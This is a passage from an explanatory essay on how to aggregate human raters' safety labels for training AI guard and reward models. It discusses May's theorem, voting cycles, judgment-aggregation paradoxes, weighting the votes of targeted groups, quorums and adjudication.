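- **Neutrality:** if everyone switched their vote, the result would switch too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if someone changes their vote to an option, the result never moves away from that option, and a tie is broken in its favour.

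Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The proof for an even number of raters starts with an equal split. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Switching every vote leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Positive responsiveness means that changing one vote then decides the result for the side that gained it, and further changes in the same direction can't undo that. The argument for an odd number is similar.

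Neutrality is the hardest condition to defend for safety labels. It requires a rule to treat "safe" and "unsafe" alike, although passing instructions for a nerve agent does far more harm than blocking a harmless chemistry answer. A rule that blocks an output when two of five raters label it "unsafe" breaks neutrality, because the output needs four "safe" labels to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the presumption of innocence in jury trials as a case where breaking neutrality may be justified. A developer could similarly presume that replies about nerve agents are unsafe and that replies about history are safe.

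Anonymity, the condition that all raters' votes are treated alike, is also open to question. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that the votes of more experienced raters might count for more, and the votes of raters influenced by others might count for less. They leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI development.

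Positive responsiveness rules out the common practice of cleaning data by keeping only outputs on which at least four of five raters agree. An output with a three-to-two vote is then left undecided, and changing one vote may still not give it a label.

Even where all four conditions are reasonable, the theorem does not address who should vote. It can show that a rule gives five hired raters an equal say, but not that those raters represent the millions of people the guard model may affect. Conitzer and colleagues recommend starting from everyone the system will affect, then choosing raters who represent them, perhaps with methods used to select citizens' assemblies. The affected people could also elect representatives.

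May's theorem also covers only two options. When raters rank three replies, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank them A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no reply wins a majority against both of the others.

Reward models can face this problem because developers often reduce each comparison to its majority label before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Using majority labels instead of every comparison can change which reply wins. Of the three replies about household cleaners that two groups ranked, the detailed reply wins under Copeland, but training on every comparison favours the general warning, which has the highest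 Borda count.

### When majorities contradict each other

Many safety policies have several parts, and the majority vote on each part can contradict the majority vote on the overall verdict. Suppose a reply about mixing cleaners breaks the policy if it both gives enough detail to make a toxic gas and goes beyond the warnings on the bottles. Three raters judge each part, then apply the policy correctly to their own answers.

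| | Enough detail? | Goes beyond the bottles? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | Safe |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | Safe |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Unsafe |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Safe |

A majority of raters judges that the reply meets each of the two conditions for being unsafe, but a majority also judges that it is safe. If three raters were independently and equally likely to answer yes or no on each condition, this would happen for about 9% of replies.

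A dataset that stores both the parts and the verdict then contains training examples that break its own policy. A guard model that learns to give reasons before its verdict would train on two reasons for "unsafe" followed by the verdict "safe". Two developers could also get opposite labels from the same file if one uses the recorded verdict and the other derives a verdict from the parts.

The reverse can happen when any one of several harms makes an output unsafe, as in BeaverTails with its 14 categories. Suppose three raters each flag a reply under a different category. All three consider the reply unsafe, but no category is flagged by a majority, so combining the majority labels for each category would label the reply safe.

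List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of answers in which each rater is consistent, ignore who gave which answers, and treat every question the same way. When some questions are logically connected, as the parts and the verdict are here, no such rule always produces complete and consistent answers.

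A group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit discuss several possibilities. One is that the raters vote only on the parts, and the developer works out the verdict from the policy. This gives every verdict a stated reason, which suits a written policy. But it can overrule most of the raters, and whether it errs towards caution depends on the policy's wording. In the example about cleaners, where both parts have to be true, it labels the reply unsafe. In the BeaverTails example, where one harm is enough, it would pass a reply that all three raters had flagged.

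Another option is to require more support for every answer. With *q* connected questions, the accepted answers can't contradict each other if more than (q − 1)/q of the raters support each one. The two parts and the verdict make three questions, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous. With the 14 BeaverTails categories and a verdict, any panel of up to 15 raters would have to be unanimous, and many outputs would get no label.

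Discussion can help if it brings raters closer together. Majority answers are always consistent with each other when an odd number of raters can be ordered so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side of all those who answer no. Raters who differ only in strictness would fit such an order. The raters in the example don't, because Rater 1 is stricter about detail and Rater 2 is stricter about what goes beyond the bottles.

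Majority labels can also be inconsistent across outputs. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn of this for subjective tasks, and say that voting treats a rater's judgments of different items as unrelated. If one majority passes a quoted slur and another flags a very similar quotation, a model trained on both labels may learn a boundary that no rater would defend.

### Who is affected, and how much?

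As the Pell Grant example showed, a binary vote doesn't record how much each person cares. If everyone has the same amount at stake, the majority is still a good choice, because it leaves the fewest people on the losing side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when the stakes differ, the total benefit is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to what that voter stands to gain or lose.

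Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) make this objection for hate speech in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They argue that the people a text targets are usually well placed to judge it, both because they suffer the harm and because their experience helps them recognise it. The greater harm they suffer supports giving their judgments extra weight out of fairness, while their better recognition supports it even if the vote is only meant to find facts.

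A small group can rarely decide a majority label. If 10% of the rater pool belongs to the targeted group, 59% of random five-person panels will include no one from that group, and fewer than 1% will include the three or more members needed for a majority.

Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict the missing opinions with two language models. One predicts which group a text targets, and the other predicts how offensive a given rater would find it, from 0 to 4. Five people rated each text in their data and also answered questions about themselves and their experiences online. The average error in predicting the mean rating from members of the targeted group was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were.

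The method could help moderators find texts on which the targeted group may disagree with the majority. But these figures are prediction errors, so they don't show how often the group would reverse the majority's verdict. The system also has to identify the targeted group first. On 100 texts that the researchers checked by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if all its members agreed. They recommend using the predictions to decide when to collect more labels or hand a decision to people from the community, but not as a substitute for recruiting those people as raters.

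A stricter blocking rule can harm the group it is meant to protect. Fleisig and colleagues cite an earlier finding that raters were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive when told that it was in that dialect or probably by a Black author. Raters who lack this context may flag harmless posts by members of the group.

Asking raters how strongly they hold a view is harder than asking for a verdict. Halpern and colleagues describe studies that get more information by asking each rater for two comparisons, having them choose the best of three replies, or recording how long they take to answer. These methods work only under assumptions about how people choose, and a slow answer may just mean the rater was reading carefully.

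### The case for equal votes

Weighting votes by stakes gives someone the power to decide whose stakes are higher. On a panel of five, a rater with ten times the weight of each of the others decides every case alone, so any mistake that person makes becomes the label. Some texts set two groups against each other, for example by accusing one of hurting the other, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have trouble with them. An equal vote avoids ranking people's claims, which is an advantage when the developer has no good way to rank them.

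A majority label is also simple. Anyone who has the votes can check it, whereas a weighted label depends on estimates that outsiders may not be able to reproduce. The developer doesn't need to ask raters about their race, religion or sexuality, which they may be unable to disclose safely in countries that persecute their group.

A majority label limits the influence of a few extreme raters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. When an odd number of raters vote 0 or 1, the majority label is the median vote and the soft label is the mean. Changing one vote out of five always moves the soft label by 0.2, but it changes the majority label only when the other four votes are tied.

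Majority voting limits the influence of any one rater, which matters most in comparison with rules that let a single flag decide. Under a single-flag rule, a rater who flags everything would make every output unsafe. Under a majority of five, at least two of the other four raters would also have to flag the output. Single-flag rules get worse as panels grow. If 25 raters each wrongly flag 5% of safe outputs independently, 72% of safe outputs will get at least one flag. A guard model trained on those labels would refuse many ordinary questions about medicine, history or household chemicals.

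These arguments support deciding by majority when the people affected have similar stakes and the panel represents them. They are much weaker when a small group bears most of the harm. They also don't show that the threshold should be one half, because a rule that requires two flags out of five also counts every rater equally.

### Choosing the voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who combine conflicting labels are already making a collective choice, and should deliberately choose the rule for combining them. In one of their proposals, several raters rank the same set of replies, a stated voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. Another proposal resembles jury learning, but combines the predicted ratings of a simulated sample that represents the whole population. This could correct for an unbalanced rater pool, but only if the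 predictions are accurate for the people the pool underrepresents.

People can still disagree about which rule to use after one has been named. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three established voting methods each pick a different winner. The choice is simpler with two labels because it is mainly about how many flags should be enough to label an item unsafe.

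Later proposals replace the single winner with a mixture. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose among replies at random, using probabilities that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote on average. A lottery can split the probability among replies when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But if one option beats all the others, it gets all the probability, so a lottery between "safe" and "unsafe" gives the same result as a majority vote.

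A good voting rule can also lose its properties in training. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that scores replies by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one reply above another that every rater preferred. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so those with more influence on the fit can outweigh a unanimous one. Developers should check that the trained model preserves the rankings on which all raters agreed.

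When groups of raters consistently disagree, a developer can train a separate model for each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree and reports better results on subjective language tasks than using majority labels or modeling each rater individually. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that, without grouping raters, fits several reward models whose combined choices match the proportions of raters' preferences. An operator could then show users several replies or let each user choose a standard.

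Conitzer and colleagues compare separate standards to friends who disagree about dinner and go to different restaurants. They also note that some decisions can't be split, such as a national government's choice of one system for all its citizens. Separate standards also work poorly for harms to third parties. A user's tolerance for crude jokes can reasonably affect what that user reads, but being willing to see bomb recipes doesn't protect the people a bomb could hurt.

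### When to stop counting votes

Of the three causes of disagreement, an ambiguous policy is the least suited to voting. If raters split over whether a policy allows safety warnings, a majority vote decides the label for one reply, but the next panel will face the same question. The developer should instead clarify the policy, then have raters relabel the affected outputs.

Some outputs need a decision before anyone can revise the policy, or need knowledge that the raters lack. These cases suit adjudication, in which a designated person or small panel reviews the case and decides. List and Pettit describe a limited version, in which someone decides only when the group's answers conflict and members can appeal. An adjudicator of safety labels should record which part of the policy they based the decision on and keep the original votes, so that others can check whether the same dispute keeps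 coming back.

The table matches common situations to rules. A dataset can use several rules, for example a quorum for weapons and soft labels for crude humour.

| Situation | Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy settles the answer, raters are about equally accurate, and the costs and base rate give a quorum of more than half | Majority | Mostly independent errors |
| No fact settles the answer, but one decision has to apply to everyone and stakes are similar | Majority | A panel that represents the people affected |
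| The policy settles the answer, but some raters are known to be more accurate | Weighted vote | A trusted sample that includes rare kinds of harm |
| Unsafe outputs are rare, or misses and false alarms have very different costs | Quorum | Estimates of sensitivity, specificity, base rate and costs |
| The operator wants to know how many people object, or will choose the threshold later | Soft label | A stated rater pool and enough raters per output |
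| Groups hold stable, different standards, and the product can serve them separately | Separate group models | Labels linked to raters, and little risk to third parties |
| The policy is ambiguous, its parts contradict the verdict, or the panel lacks the necessary knowledge | Adjudication, followed by a revised policy if needed | A qualified decision-maker, recorded reasons and a way to appeal |
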